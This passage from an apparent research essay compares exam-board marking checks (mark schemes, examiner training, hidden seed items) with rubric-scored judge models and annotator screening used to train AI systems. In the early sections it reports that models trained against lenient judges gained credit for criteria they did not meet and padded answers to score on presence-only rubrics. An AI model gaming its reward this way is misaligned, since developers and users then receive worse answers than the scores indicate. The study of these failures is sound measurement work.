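|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medical | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Although the weak judge had an 83% agreement rate, by the end of training the model didn't meet about two in three of the medical criteria that the judge newly credited it with meeting. On HealthBench, which wasn't used in training, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

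The judges made three kinds of mistake, in similar numbers. They accepted part of a requirement as the whole, credited something the response only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the specific one. In the tides example, a judge might give credit for mentioning the Moon alone when the criterion asks for both the Moon and the Sun. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions.

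The second group resembles the generosity of examiners who do "a lot of work on behalf of the candidate". Fan and Yoon (2026) call an extreme form of this vacuous credit in *MetaRubric*. In one example, a patient with a stent asks how often to have check-ups and whether that depends on the region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The response says only that guidelines differ between regions and gives no schedule, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

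To measure how much verdicts depend on the required content, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had received credit and used another model to delete everything that met the criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When the researchers deleted generic statements instead, the judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Deleting the required content therefore reduced credit more than deleting generic statements did, but a model could still usually earn credit without providing that content.

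To address this, Fan and Yoon ask the judge for three scores between 0 and 1 on each criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The lowest score becomes the credit for that criterion. They also rewrite loose criteria during training, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". These changes, along with others to the rewards, raised accuracy on a medical question-answering test by 6 to 20 percentage points compared with a fixed rubric and an ordinary judge. On the hard part of HealthBench, the gain was only about 3 points.

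Better judging can't fully make up for an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong judge with its untrained version. The panel preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were more complete by 1.07 points, but worse on factual correctness (0.85 points), relevance (1.10) and conciseness (2.91). Overall quality on medical questions did fall less in training with the strong judge (0.95 points) than with the weak one (2.26).

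The remaining decline likely occurred because 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted material. A model can score well on such a rubric by adding more material. Exam candidates who try this run out of time, and examiners can refuse to give marks for a list that mixes right and wrong answers. The panel is made up of models, so it could be wrong about quality, but judge models tend to favour longer responses, which makes its preference for the shorter ones more convincing. The study didn't test whether adding penalties would solve the problem.

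### Dropping and reweighting criteria

A developer can also keep the rubric's wording and change how much each verdict counts. *RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) drops criteria on which the judge keeps changing its verdict. The judge assesses each of 16 responses to a prompt five times. A criterion reliably separates two responses if the judge passes one all five times and the other never. If it passes both two or three times, any difference between single verdicts on them is mostly luck.

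Let $\phi$ be the correlation between repeated verdicts on the same response. The reliability of the average of $K$ verdicts is then

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\phi}{1+(K-1)\phi}$$

With $\phi = 0.2$, one verdict has a reliability of 0.20, while the average of five has a reliability of 0.56. With $\phi = 0.1$, the average of five reaches only 0.36. The method keeps a criterion if the reliability of the average is probably at least 0.5, meaning that real differences between responses account for at least half of the variation in the averages. It also keeps criteria when there is too little evidence to decide, or when the developer has protected them on principle.

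More than 40% of the criterion signals in the HealthBench training were unstable. Dropping such signals raised test scores by an average of 3.1 points for a smaller model and 3.7 for a larger one, compared with training that averaged the verdicts but kept every criterion. The gains therefore came from removing unstable signals and not just from running the judge five times.

A filter like this could remove the criteria that need the most judgment. In the tides rubric, "language a ten-year-old would understand" is the most likely to be removed, and without it the rubric would not reward the model for writing for a child. Yin and colleagues scored the final models on the full rubrics, including any criteria dropped in training, and still found that the filter improved results on average, though scores on particular criteria could still have fallen.

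The study also shows that choosing a judge for its consistency alone can mean choosing a worse one. Verdicts became more stable when the judge always chose its most probable next word, which removes random variation. But its agreement with human experts was more than 15% lower than that of a judge that reasoned at length.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, keep every criterion but replace its fixed weight. Item response theory is a branch of test theory that estimates a person's ability from which questions they got right, not just how many. Here, each response has an unknown quality $z$, and each criterion has a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$, which measures how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones:

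$$P(\text{criterion met}) = \Phi\big(a(z-b)\big)$$

A small network predicts $a$ and $b$ from the text of the prompt and criterion. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all the verdicts, assuming that most responses are near average. Suppose three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 and equal discrimination of 1. One response meets the two easiest, and another meets the two hardest but fails the easiest. Weighting the criteria equally would give both responses the same score. If quality has a standard normal distribution, the first response gets a reward of 0.34 and the second 0.25, because failing the easy criterion is strong evidence against a response.

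The benefit in training was uneven across three models. Compared with fixed weights, the average share of criteria met rose by 1.7 percentage points for one, rose by 0.1 for another and fell by 0.2 for the third, with one training run per condition. A more dependable advantage is that the method needs fewer criteria. By choosing the most informative ones for each group of responses, it came within 0.1 points of ordinary training with half the criteria.

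The method's central assumption, that every criterion reflects the same underlying quality, fails where criteria conflict, as completeness and conciseness did in the medical experiment. The method is also less transparent, because nobody can work out the reward by adding up points. An English exam board that marked this way would have to explain to a school why two candidates with the same total, whose marks differed on only two questions, received different grades.

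How much these corrections can help depends on the judge. Yazdani and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for three verdicts on each criterion. On average, only 1.27% of its verdicts differed from the majority, which leaves little random variation to filter out. Neither method would correct consistent mistakes, such as crediting an implied answer every time.

### The price of a narrower rubric

Bramley points out that markers would probably agree more on the rock question if it asked for two types other than igneous. The mark scheme would then have exactly two acceptable answers. But a pupil who knows only igneous and sedimentary rocks would get one mark instead of two for the same knowledge.

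A less reliable rubric can measure quality better if it covers more of what matters. Suppose the quality of an explanation depends equally on accuracy and clarity, which vary independently. Scores from a perfectly reliable rubric that covers only accuracy would correlate with overall quality at $\sqrt{1/2}$, or 0.71. Scores from a rubric that covers both, with reliability $r$, would correlate at $\sqrt{r}$, so the broader rubric is better whenever its reliability exceeds 0.5. At a reliability of 0.70, the correlation is 0.84.

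In exams, narrowing a rubric usually does less harm than this, because candidates who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. If accuracy and clarity correlate at 0.6, accuracy-only scores correlate with overall quality at 0.89, and the broader rubric needs a reliability of 0.80 to match them. Training can break that link, because a model can raise its accuracy score by adding facts until its explanation is unreadable. So a rubric that ranks ordinary responses well can still be a poor training target, as happened with completeness in the medical experiment.

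The main argument for detailed rubrics is that graders agree less without them. In one German study that Nagl reviews, a judge model with neither a sample solution nor a grading scheme had a weighted kappa with human graders of 0.31 on criminal law scripts and 0.58 on public law scripts. When it had both, the figures rose to 0.60 and 0.91. Detailed rubrics also make errors traceable. A developer who finds that a model has stopped asking patients where they live can check the verdicts on that criterion and fix its wording, whereas a single overall score would not show where the problem was.

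However, the benefit may come from a small part of the rubric, the official answer. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six judge configurations mark model-written answers to questions from Taiwanese national exams. For 12 questions, Lin first removed the criteria and levels, then the official answer as well. The intraclass correlation between judges was 0.880 with the full rubric, 0.888 with only the official answer and 0.628 with neither. The judges were also more lenient without the official answer, with scores rising by 7.4% of full marks.

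That is good evidence against using elaborate criteria for questions whose answers a judge can look up. It is little evidence about writing, because the judges barely distinguished between the essays under any condition and no human marked them. A request to explain the tides to a child has no official answer, so a developer who deleted the criterion about language would have no other way to convey it.

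Detailed rubrics also work poorly for good answers that the rubric writers didn't expect. Nagl gives the example of a legal problem whose first step is worth four points and whose second, worth six, arises only if the answer to the first is yes. A candidate who makes a sound case for no never reaches the second step. Counting that step limits the candidate to 4 out of 10, while leaving it out gives 4 out of 4 for less than half the work, so someone has to decide how many points the shorter answer should get.

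Adding up points can hide a fatal error too. In a Polish study that Nagl describes, a judge model gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, even though it had the examining committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental mistakes. Problems like these may help explain why lawyers in JudgmentBench put legal answers in the expected order more accurately by comparing them than by scoring them with rubrics.

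Keeping some overall judgment alongside the criteria can limit the damage. Nagl describes a hybrid that reserves up to a tenth of the points for qualities such as an unforeseen but sound solution, if the grader gives a written reason, although the rubric Nagl recommends ties every point to a step of the expected solution. Fan and Yoon give overall judgment more weight. They multiply the rubric reward by $(1+Q)/2$, where $Q$ is the lowest of the response's scores for relevance, coherence and concision. A response that meets every criterion but is badly padded loses up to half its reward, and nobody has to list every kind of padding in advance.

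## Training and qualifying markers before they start

Even a good mark scheme leaves examiners unsure how to mark some answers, such as "lava rock", so exam boards train them on real answers before live marking begins. The boards began moving this training online in the mid-2000s, and assistant examiners for most GCSE and A level papers now train that way.

### From practice answers to approval

Ofqual's *Online standardisation of assessors* (2020) describes how examiners prepare for practice marking and the approval test. They first learn to use the marking software, then read the mark scheme and browse candidates' answers without seeing any definitive marks. During practice, the software shows the definitive mark after each answer, the reasons for it and where senior examiners gave credit. The team leader's feedback should ideally follow within 24 hours.

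Ofqual wants examiners to read the explanation even when their mark is right. In one of its illustrations, an examiner gives an answer the definitive mark of three but puts one of the three ticks in the wrong place. The examiner has missed a point that deserved credit and rewarded something that didn't. The two mistakes cancel out, but on an answer that contains only one of the two statements, the examiner's mark will be one too high or too low.

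Many examiners don't get all of this training. For *Online standardisation*, Morin, Holmes and Black surveyed 12,681 examiners after the summer 2016 exams and watched eight at work. Of those surveyed, 17% said they saw no written explanations during practice, 44% said they had no personal feedback after it, and 8% said they had none at any point before live marking. Some of the eight read the explanations only when their mark was wrong. A mathematics examiner admitted skipping the intended conversation with the team leader and going straight from the practice answers to the test answers while the practice was still fresh.

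The same examiner said the board now allowed only one wrong answer out of ten in the test, down from two. Ten answers are still a small sample. If errors are independent, an examiner who marks 90% of answers acceptably will pass this test 74% of the time, and one who marks 80% acceptably will pass 38% of the time. With a second attempt, which boards may allow, the figures rise to 93% and 61%. The test keeps out very poor markers but lets through many mediocre ones, so boards have to keep checking during live marking.

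Pass marks elsewhere look lower, though they depend on how hard the test answers are to score. According to AlphaPlus, scorers for the main national school assessment in the United States need 70% agreement with expert scores on answers chosen for their difficulty. In Ontario, Canada, scoring supervisors must match the expert score on 80% of 14 to 20 answers and be within one point on the rest.

### Whether examiners need to meet

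Examiners used to train at meetings, and many would like to do so again. In Ofqual's *Quality of Marking Qualitative Research Study* (2014), critics of online training complained that they had too few chances to ask questions. At a meeting, they would have discussed many possible readings of a question before coming across them in live marking. Senior examiners also lost an opportunity to hear from practising teachers.

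Researchers in Cambridge tested whether meetings make marking more accurate. They recruited 24 psychology examiners, half of them experienced and half new, and randomly assigned half of each group to attend a meeting. Everyone read the same guidance, marked practice answers, compared their marks with a team leader's marks and explanations, and discussed a final practice batch by phone. Those who attended a meeting also went through one of the practice batches there with the team leaders.

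Before and after training, all the examiners marked 50 answers to each short question and 25 to each essay question. The training covered only half of the questions, so the researchers could see whether any improvement carried over to similar questions. They measured accuracy by the average distance between an examiner's mark and the team leader's.

| Type of question | Effect of the meeting on questions covered in training | Effect on similar questions not covered |
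|---|---|---|
| Short answers, 2 marks | Slightly more accurate | No general benefit |
| Short answers, 4 marks | No overall effect, but new examiners did worse | Very slightly more accurate |
| Factual essays, 12 marks | No overall effect, but new examiners improved less | Examiners improved less |

After training, marks were closer to the team leader's on every type of question except the four-mark one covered in the training, where accuracy fell. Marking also improved on questions that the training hadn't covered. The researchers took this as a sign that examiners had learned something general, but every group was trained, so practice from marking the first batch might have been enough to produce the improvement.

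With only six examiners in each group, one erratic marker could have shifted a result. The essays were also factual and had a prescriptive mark scheme, so meetings might still help with more open-ended writing. But other studies had similar results. AlphaPlus describes a 2004 experiment by Baird, Greatorex and Bell in which some experienced examiners agreed on an interpretation of the mark scheme at a meeting, others had the principal examiner's interpretation imposed on them, and a third group didn't meet. All three groups marked with about the same accuracy. In an American study, face-to-face training took three times as long as online training and produced marking of similar quality.

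Examiners' opinions of their training are a poor guide to whether it worked. When Knoch gave feedback to examiners of a language test for health workers, about 70% either improved but disliked the feedback or liked it but didn't improve. AlphaPlus suggests a different reason to keep some social contact: it may keep teachers involved in examining.

### Who marks well

Exam boards draw almost all their examiners from teaching. The share was more than 99% in the survey behind Ofqual's *Opportunities for improving quality of marking* (2018). Several studies have tested whether markers need a teaching background.

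Suto and Nádas (2008), in *Towards a new model of marking accuracy*, had 42 people mark the same answers to 23 biology questions after the same training. On average, they gave the principal examiner's mark this often:

| Markers | Exact agreement |
|---|---|
| Experienced examiners | 94% |
| Biology teachers new to marking | 92% |
| Biology graduates | 89% |
| Graduates in other subjects | 88% |
| People with no university education | 87% |

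Thirteen questions required only simple strategies, such as scanning for a word, and all the groups marked these almost perfectly, so nearly all of the difference between groups came from the other ten. On those, a marker's general level of education predicted accuracy best, ahead of education in biology, teaching experience and marking experience. Suto and Nádas suggest that the main skill is following instructions and reading the mark scheme as its author intended. However, the experienced examiners also tended to be better educated, so the study can't fully separate the effects of education and experience.

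The results for English are similar. *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking* (Meadows and Billington, 2010) compared 97 examiners, 81 trainee teachers, 99 English undergraduates and 82 undergraduates in other subjects. The four groups were equally accurate overall. Examiners were more consistent than undergraduates but no more consistent than trainee teachers, and some undergraduates marked as well as the best examiners. Some questions were harder for particular groups to mark, and surface features such as the maximum mark didn't predict which. In science, Pointer's *A Rasch analysis of the quality of marking of GCSE Science* found that marking outside one's own specialism made at most a minor difference.

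If some undergraduates can match the best examiners, testing applicants makes more sense than relying on their CVs. *Thinking about making the right mark*, a 2009 study by Suto, Greatorex and Nádas, found that training helped most with questions that need complex judgment, and helped inexperienced markers more than experienced ones. AI developers often hire people who have never marked anything, so they probably have more to gain from training than exam boards do.

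### Screening and training annotators

Some AI projects use nearly the same steps as exam boards. For *QA-Align* (2021), a dataset that links matching statements in different texts, researchers first published a "trap" task to find capable crowdworkers. Those who did well read detailed guidelines, answered a survey and completed three practice rounds with feedback. The researchers then kept six of the best workers.

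*The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) describes a smaller project, in which five political science graduates divided contributions to French public consultations into separate arguments. They attended a live briefing, saw example annotations and completed three practice items. A third of the way through the work, four of them met to discuss items on which they had disagreed, and the fifth received a report. Their average disagreement score for where to divide the text then fell from 0.10 to 0.08. The researchers credit the meeting, but there was no comparison group, so the improvement could also have come from practice.

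The most detailed recent account from a large developer is *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which describes Meta's preference dataset, Community Alignment. For the dataset, 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made 233,319 comparisons. They chose the best of four responses to each prompt. A labelling company hired them at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. The instructions told them to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value, so the team had no correct answers to test them against.

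The team tested attention and effort instead. Every annotator began with ten practice conversations in the same form as the real task. Some of these were attention tests, in which only one response was relevant. If the prompt was for a school science essay, one response was an essay and the others were about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. The team removed anyone who failed two of these tests. It also held back each group of 500 annotators who shared a country and language until the group had passed 85% of its tests.

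Those rules are looser than they sound. Attention tests made up 9.4% of the practice tasks, or about one per person, so many annotators never had the chance to fail two. Someone who clicks at random has a one in four chance of passing each test. A group of 500 that includes 100 random clickers can therefore reach an 85% pass rate if everyone else passes every time.

The written reasons were probably a better safeguard. During practice, annotators had to justify every choice, and auditors rated the reasons in a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations as high, medium or low quality. A group could start real work only if at least 85% were rated medium or high. After that, the team asked for reasons for 28% of annotations and removed people who repeatedly gave poor ones, copied and pasted them or seemed to be using AI to write them. It removed more than 350 people in all, about one for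 every ten who contributed to the dataset.

Asking for reasons, like reading the explanation behind a correct mark as Ofqual advises, can show how someone reached their verdict. But while a senior examiner can tell an examiner that a reason is wrong, Meta's auditors could only judge whether a reason showed thought, because preferring the shorter answer is as legitimate as preferring the longer one.

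The managers who audited the annotators' reasons needed them in English, so even annotators who judged responses in Hindi or Portuguese had to write their reasons in English. The team acknowledges that this may have made it harder to recruit people with less education outside English-speaking countries. The audit may therefore have narrowed the wide range of preferences that the dataset was meant to capture.

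### Selecting people who agree

OpenAI chose the contractors for InstructGPT partly by how often they agreed with its researchers' own labels. This kind of screening can raise agreement without making the labels more valid. Suppose that half of all annotators like short answers and half like detailed ones, and that each follows this taste on 80% of pairs that differ only in length. Two annotators with the same taste agree 68% of the time and two with opposite tastes 32%, so a randomly chosen pair agrees 50% of the time. If the researchers like detailed answers and hire only people who share their taste, agreement rises to 68%, even though the annotators are no more careful. The reward model will then learn to prefer detailed answers, although half of the original pool likes short ones.

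Exam boards can reasonably reply that standardisation exists to make examiners agree with the people who set the standard. Schools prepare candidates for a published syllabus and can read past mark schemes. If an examiner marks by a private idea of a good essay, even an excellent one, a candidate's result depends on who reads the script. Ontario tells its scorers that they may have to set aside how they would judge the same work in their own classrooms.

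Training markers to a shared standard works only if the standard is sound. *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers*, an article from Cambridge Assessment, questions the usual assumption that the principal examiner's marks are absolutely correct. If that examiner has misread a question, good training will teach the whole team the same misreading, and the markers will still agree with one another.

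The reply also assumes that the task has a standard. *CommunityBench* (2026) asked annotators which of two responses better fitted the written profile of an online community, and told them to avoid personal bias. A developer could reasonably reject applicants who keep ignoring the profile. Community Alignment asked for personal opinions, so rejecting people for unusual choices would have defeated its purpose. Even worked examples can influence opinion. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) gave its annotators, some of whom were professional examiners of English as a foreign language, sample questions with correct answers. It left out sample explanations so as not to influence their idea of a good explanation.

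Most preference labelling involves both kinds of judgment. In the email to the landlord, the wrong date is an error, while the warmth of the tone is a matter of taste. A developer can test applicants on altered dates and leave tone out of the test. One project described in *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) did something similar when it asked people whether tweets were offensive. It checked annotators only against tweets that the researchers considered clearly harmless or highly offensive, so a wrong answer was more likely to mean carelessness than a different point of view. Researchers can misjudge which cases are clear, but they can check by first giving the test items to a varied group of careful people and dropping any that the group disagrees on.

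## Hidden pre-marked items as a check on markers

Even an examiner who did well in the approval test may get tired or start to misremember the mark scheme, so exam boards use seeds to keep testing examiners during live marking.

### How seeding works

Rhead and colleagues describe the procedure that boards use for most on-screen marking:

1. Before live marking, senior examiners choose some candidates' answers as seeds.
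2. One or more senior examiners settle the definitive mark for each seed. This mark counts towards the candidate's result.
3. The board sets a tolerance for each question.
4. The software hides the seeds in each examiner's work, at a rate of about one answer in 20.
5. The software compares the examiner's mark with the definitive mark.
6. An examiner who stays within tolerance carries on. If an examiner doesn't, a senior colleague gives guidance or retraining, or stops the examiner and passes the remaining answers to others.

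*Marking of examination scripts*, from the Welsh exam board WJEC (CBAC in Welsh), describes the board's version of this check. Examiners mark eight seeds for each question before live marking and more seeds throughout it. An examiner who falls below the standard on one question must stop marking that question until they have discussed the problem with a team leader or the principal examiner. The board can also permanently bar an examiner from a single question and let them continue marking the rest.

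Boards choose tolerances largely by judgment. Pinot de Moira's *Identifying Errant Markers*, a study for the exam board AQA, found no statistical theory for setting them in the published research. The study used tolerances similar to AQA's for short-answer papers, allowing no difference on questions worth up to three marks, one mark on questions worth four to six, and two marks on anything larger. When the two-mark tolerance was applied to English essays worth 27 marks, more than half of the examiners' marks fell outside it.

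Seeding hardly improves marks directly, because the definitive mark replaces the examiner's on only one answer in 20. Its value depends on how well it identifies examiners who need help and what the board then does about them.

### How many seeds a check needs

Suppose an examiner marks 400 answers, of which 20 are seeds, and must be within tolerance on at least 16 of them. An examiner who is right 90% of the time fails by missing five or more:

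$$P(\text{fail}) = \sum_{k=5}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{20-k} \approx 0.04$$

An examiner who is right only 70% of the time has about a 24% chance of passing. In a team of 90 good examiners and 10 poor ones, the check would stop about four of the good examiners and eight of the poor ones. A third of those stopped would be good, which is a strong reason to talk to examiners before dismissing them.

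| Seeds | Needed to pass | Examiner who is right 90% of the time fails | Examiner who is right 70% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 4.3% | 23.8% |
| 20 | 17 | 13.3% | 10.7% |
| 40 | 32 | 1.6% | 11.1% |
| 80 | 64 | 0.2% | 3.0% |

A higher pass mark catches more poor examiners but also stops more good ones. More seeds reduce both kinds of error, but with 80 seeds examiners would spend a fifth of their time on answers that somebody has already marked.

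The check is also slow. An examiner who is right 70% of the time takes about 17 seeds on average to make a fifth mistake, and will have marked more than 300 real answers by then.

Boards can gather more evidence without seeding more often by keeping a running total. An examiner who marks 2,000 answers sees about 100 seeds. If the board tests each block of 20 separately, an examiner who is right 90% of the time has a 20% chance of failing at least one of the five blocks. If it requires 80 out of 100 instead, that chance falls below 0.1%, and an examiner who is right 70% of the time has only a 1.6% chance of passing. However, a running total can hide a recent decline. Someone who gets 76 of the first 80 seeds right and only 10 of the next 20 still passes with 86, so it makes sense to check the latest block as well.

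Tolerance affects the result at least as much as the number of seeds. Pinot de Moira simulated examiners who each marked 500 English essays out of 27 and failed after three seeds outside tolerance:

| Tolerance | 10 seeds | 25 seeds | 50 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 marks | 96% fail | 100% fail | 100% fail |
| 4 marks | 26% fail | 97% fail | 100% fail |
| 6 marks | 0% fail | 15% fail | 73% fail |
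| 8 marks | 0% fail | 0% fail | 4% fail |

These figures give the chance that a typical member of the team fails, though Pinot de Moira presents them as the chance of identifying an "errant" marker. All the simulated examiners' errors came from the same distribution, so none was worse than the others. A tolerance of two marks with 25 seeds would stop every examiner, good or poor.

An examiner could also fail through bad luck, because some seeds are harder than others. *Seeds of Doubt* (Pinot de Moira, 2013) analysed 52,991 marks that AQA's examiners gave to seeds. A model that took account of the question's maximum mark, the question and the paper left most of the variation in examiners' errors unexplained. About 61% of the unexplained variation was between individual marked responses, and the rest was between questions or papers. That 61% reflects differences between examiners as well as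 the difficulty of particular answers, but it suggests that two seeds for the same question aren't interchangeable.

These calculations treat a marker's accuracy as fixed, but markers may adjust their effort depending on how they are checked. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, modelled an annotator who earns a bonus for passing a test on $n$ gold items. With many gold items, a hard-working annotator is almost certain to pass, and can therefore put in less effort until passing is no longer almost certain. To prevent this, the company has to set the pass mark close to the standard it wants, so that even good work might fail.

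They proved that even with the best-designed bonus of this kind, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks in the worst case only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, where $n$ is the number of gold items. By that formula, increasing the gold items from 20 to 80 reduces the variance by a factor of about 2.4. For an examiner whose accuracy stays at 90%, the same increase reduces it by a factor of about 20.

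### How seeding fails

A board that picks only straightforward answers as seeds will learn little about how examiners handle difficult ones. An examiner could pass every check and still not know how to mark an answer such as "lava rock". Rhead and colleagues warn in their 2018 update that it would be "very easy to artificially improve the metrics" by choosing easy seeds. Boards may also do this with good intentions, because a mark of 6 is easier to defend on a clear answer than on a debatable one.

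Seeds can also cover too narrow a range of marks. Rhead and colleagues give the example of a ten-mark question whose seeds all have definitive marks from 3 to 7. If an examiner never gave more than 8, these seeds would not reveal it, and the best candidates would each lose two marks. They recommend choosing seeds from the whole range, including answers worth zero and full marks.

When examiners most often give a seed a mark other than the definitive one, Rhead and colleagues acknowledge "a possibility that the definitive mark is wrong". Boards keep no formal record of who settled each definitive mark, which makes a doubtful one harder to trace. If 25 out of 30 examiners give 4 to a seed with a definitive mark of 6, the board may be about to retrain 25 people who marked it correctly. But the majority can also be wrong, for instance if most of them spotted a keyword and missed that a biology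 candidate had used it incorrectly. Senior examiners need to reread the answer before they change the mark or retrain anyone.

At some boards, a panel of senior examiners decides the definitive marks. *A review of literature on item-level marker agreement* (Curcin, 2010) describes research on why small groups make poor decisions. Members tend to go along with the majority, and a leader who has the final say listens most to advisers who sound confident or already agree. The review also describes a study of such panels for five exam units at the board OCR, which found that the longer and more contentious the panel's discussion of a seed, the less often examiners later agreed with the panel's mark. Length and contentiousness predicted agreement at least as well as the question's maximum mark did. A board could therefore use them to identify seeds to review, but dropping every contentious seed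 would leave only the easy ones.

Examiners may remember seeds, the pre-marked answers hidden among their work. In some marking systems, the people who settled the definitive marks later mark the same seeds themselves. Other examiners see the definitive mark in feedback and can use it if the seed comes up again. In both cases the examiner appears more accurate than they are on new answers. Showing each examiner each seed only once would solve this, but it requires more seeds, and senior examiners have to mark them all before live marking begins.

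The last failure comes from using seed results to judge the boards. Ofqual calculates its grade probabilities from them and has considered setting thresholds for acceptable marking. Suppose a question has ten seeds. Examiners match the definitive mark 95% of the time on eight of them and 50% of the time on two awkward ones, which makes 86% overall. A board that deleted the awkward seeds would raise its figure to 95% without any change in the marking, but would lose the two seeds most likely to expose a misunderstanding. Rhead and colleagues therefore urge caution, because thresholds that compromise live monitoring would harm the marking quality they are meant to improve.

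### Gold items and attention checks for annotators

AI projects use two similar checks. A gold item looks like ordinary work but has a known answer. An attention check, like those in Meta's practice tasks, is easy to answer for anyone who reads it.

For a dataset at Amazon Web Services, described in *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had three trained annotators rate each of 5,364 model responses on six qualities. To check the annotators' attention, the team spoiled responses by pairing them with the wrong prompt, reversing the word order in each sentence or deleting up to a third of the characters. It removed annotators who repeatedly failed to give these responses low ratings, and had other annotators redo their work. In the final data, accuracy on the checks was above 97%, though removing annotators who failed would itself have raised that figure.

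The gold items were a random sample of 210 responses, which three more experienced annotators also rated. The team counted a rating as accurate if it fell within the range from those annotators' lowest rating to their highest, rather than requiring it to match one definitive rating.

| Quality | Ratings within the experts' range | Correlation with the experts' average ratings | All three annotators agreed (full dataset) |
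|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 95% | 0.12 | 88% |
| Logical robustness | 95% | 0.23 | 87% |
| Logical correctness | 92% | 0.37 | 90% |
| Faithfulness | 92% | 0.21 | 83% |
| Completeness | 87% | 0.47 | 67% |
| Helpfulness | 84% | 0.56 | 68% |

The average accuracy was 91%, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues conclude that the annotators understood the guidelines as well as the experts did. The correlations were less encouraging. Annotators' conciseness ratings were almost always within the range but barely correlated with the experts' ratings. Most responses got similar ratings for conciseness, so someone who gave the usual rating every time would also have had high accuracy. Helpfulness had the lowest accuracy, partly because its scale had seven points instead of five, but the highest correlation. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of markers, averaged only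 0.28 over the full dataset.

Accepting any rating within the experts' range keeps annotators from failing over a legitimate difference of opinion. But the range is widest on the items that experts disagree about most, so those items are the easiest to pass. If three experts rate a response 2, 3 and 5, almost any rating passes. A project that uses ranges should therefore also calculate what an annotator would score by always giving the most common rating.

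Liu and colleagues compared ordinary-looking gold items with more obvious checks. They asked 90 people on the recruitment site Prolific to pick the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were gold items. Half the participants saw the gold pairs unchanged, and the other half saw them with an instruction in the prompt to select a particular response. All the participants knew a bonus depended on a hidden check.

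On the other seven pairs, participants who passed the ordinary-looking check were right 92.2% of the time, and those who failed it 81.1%. With the explicit instruction, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gap between careful and careless participants was therefore 11 percentage points with the ordinary-looking check and 7 with the instruction. This is expected, since a person who is skimming can still notice an instruction. But 4 points on seven pairs is less than a third of a pair per person, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the ordinary-looking check separates the two groups better.

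### Why preference pairs are harder to seed

A guess is more likely to succeed on a pair of responses than on an exam question. If an eight-mark answer has a definitive mark of 6 and a tolerance of one mark, someone who picks a mark at random passes a third of the time. Someone who picks the better of two responses at random is right half the time. Twenty pre-marked pairs with a pass mark of 16 are still enough to catch an annotator who guesses every time, who would pass with a probability of only 0.6%. An annotator who reads 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest is harder to catch. If the pairs are obvious enough that anyone who reads them chooses correctly, this annotator is right 80% of the time on average and passes with a probability of 63%, even though 40% of the labels are guesses.

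Pairs with an obvious better response also test only whether annotators are paying attention. An annotator who rejects a response with scrambled words may still miss a changed date in an email to a landlord. Harder pairs would test judgment, but careful people disagree on many of them.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, work out what this does to a check. Let $\eta$ be the share of pairs that an annotator judges carefully, with guesses on the rest. Let $p$ be the probability that a careful annotator prefers response A, and $p_e$ the probability that the expert does. Then

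$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1}{2} + 2\eta\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

If both probabilities are 95%, a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert on 90.5% of pairs and a guesser on 50%. Thirteen pairs are enough to tell the two apart with at most a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other. If both probabilities are 60%, the careful annotator agrees on only 52% of pairs, and telling the two apart as reliably takes about 6,800 pairs.

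Real preference data contains some pairs with a clear winner and others on which people disagree. Liu, Wang and colleagues used preference models to estimate how people would split on the pairs in four datasets. For three of them, even the best possible test would need roughly 100 to 500 checked labels to judge one annotator with reasonable confidence. The fourth, in which most pairs had a clear winner, needed far fewer. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, checking several hundred of them would take so much expert time that the experts might as well do the labelling, and the company would still need a way to check the experts.

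Contested pairs do more harm when the project treats the majority's choice as correct. On pairs that split people 60 to 40, a careful annotator matches the majority 60% of the time and has only a 5% chance of matching it on at least 16 out of 20. The check would remove nearly everyone and would favour people who share the majority's taste, as hiring by agreement does.

### Choosing and scoring gold pairs

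The simplest remedy is to seed only pairs on which experts are unanimous. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this, though its task involved categories instead of preferences. Crowdworkers decided whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants, and an expert who couldn't see their answers then judged 120 of the comments. The expert agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowdworkers had been unanimous.

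A few experts can all agree by chance, however. When people split 60 to 40 on a pair, three experts will all choose the same response 28% of the time, and seven experts will do so 3% of the time. A project that can hire only three should also ask them for reasons, and keep the pairs where the reason is a clear error rather than a matter of taste.

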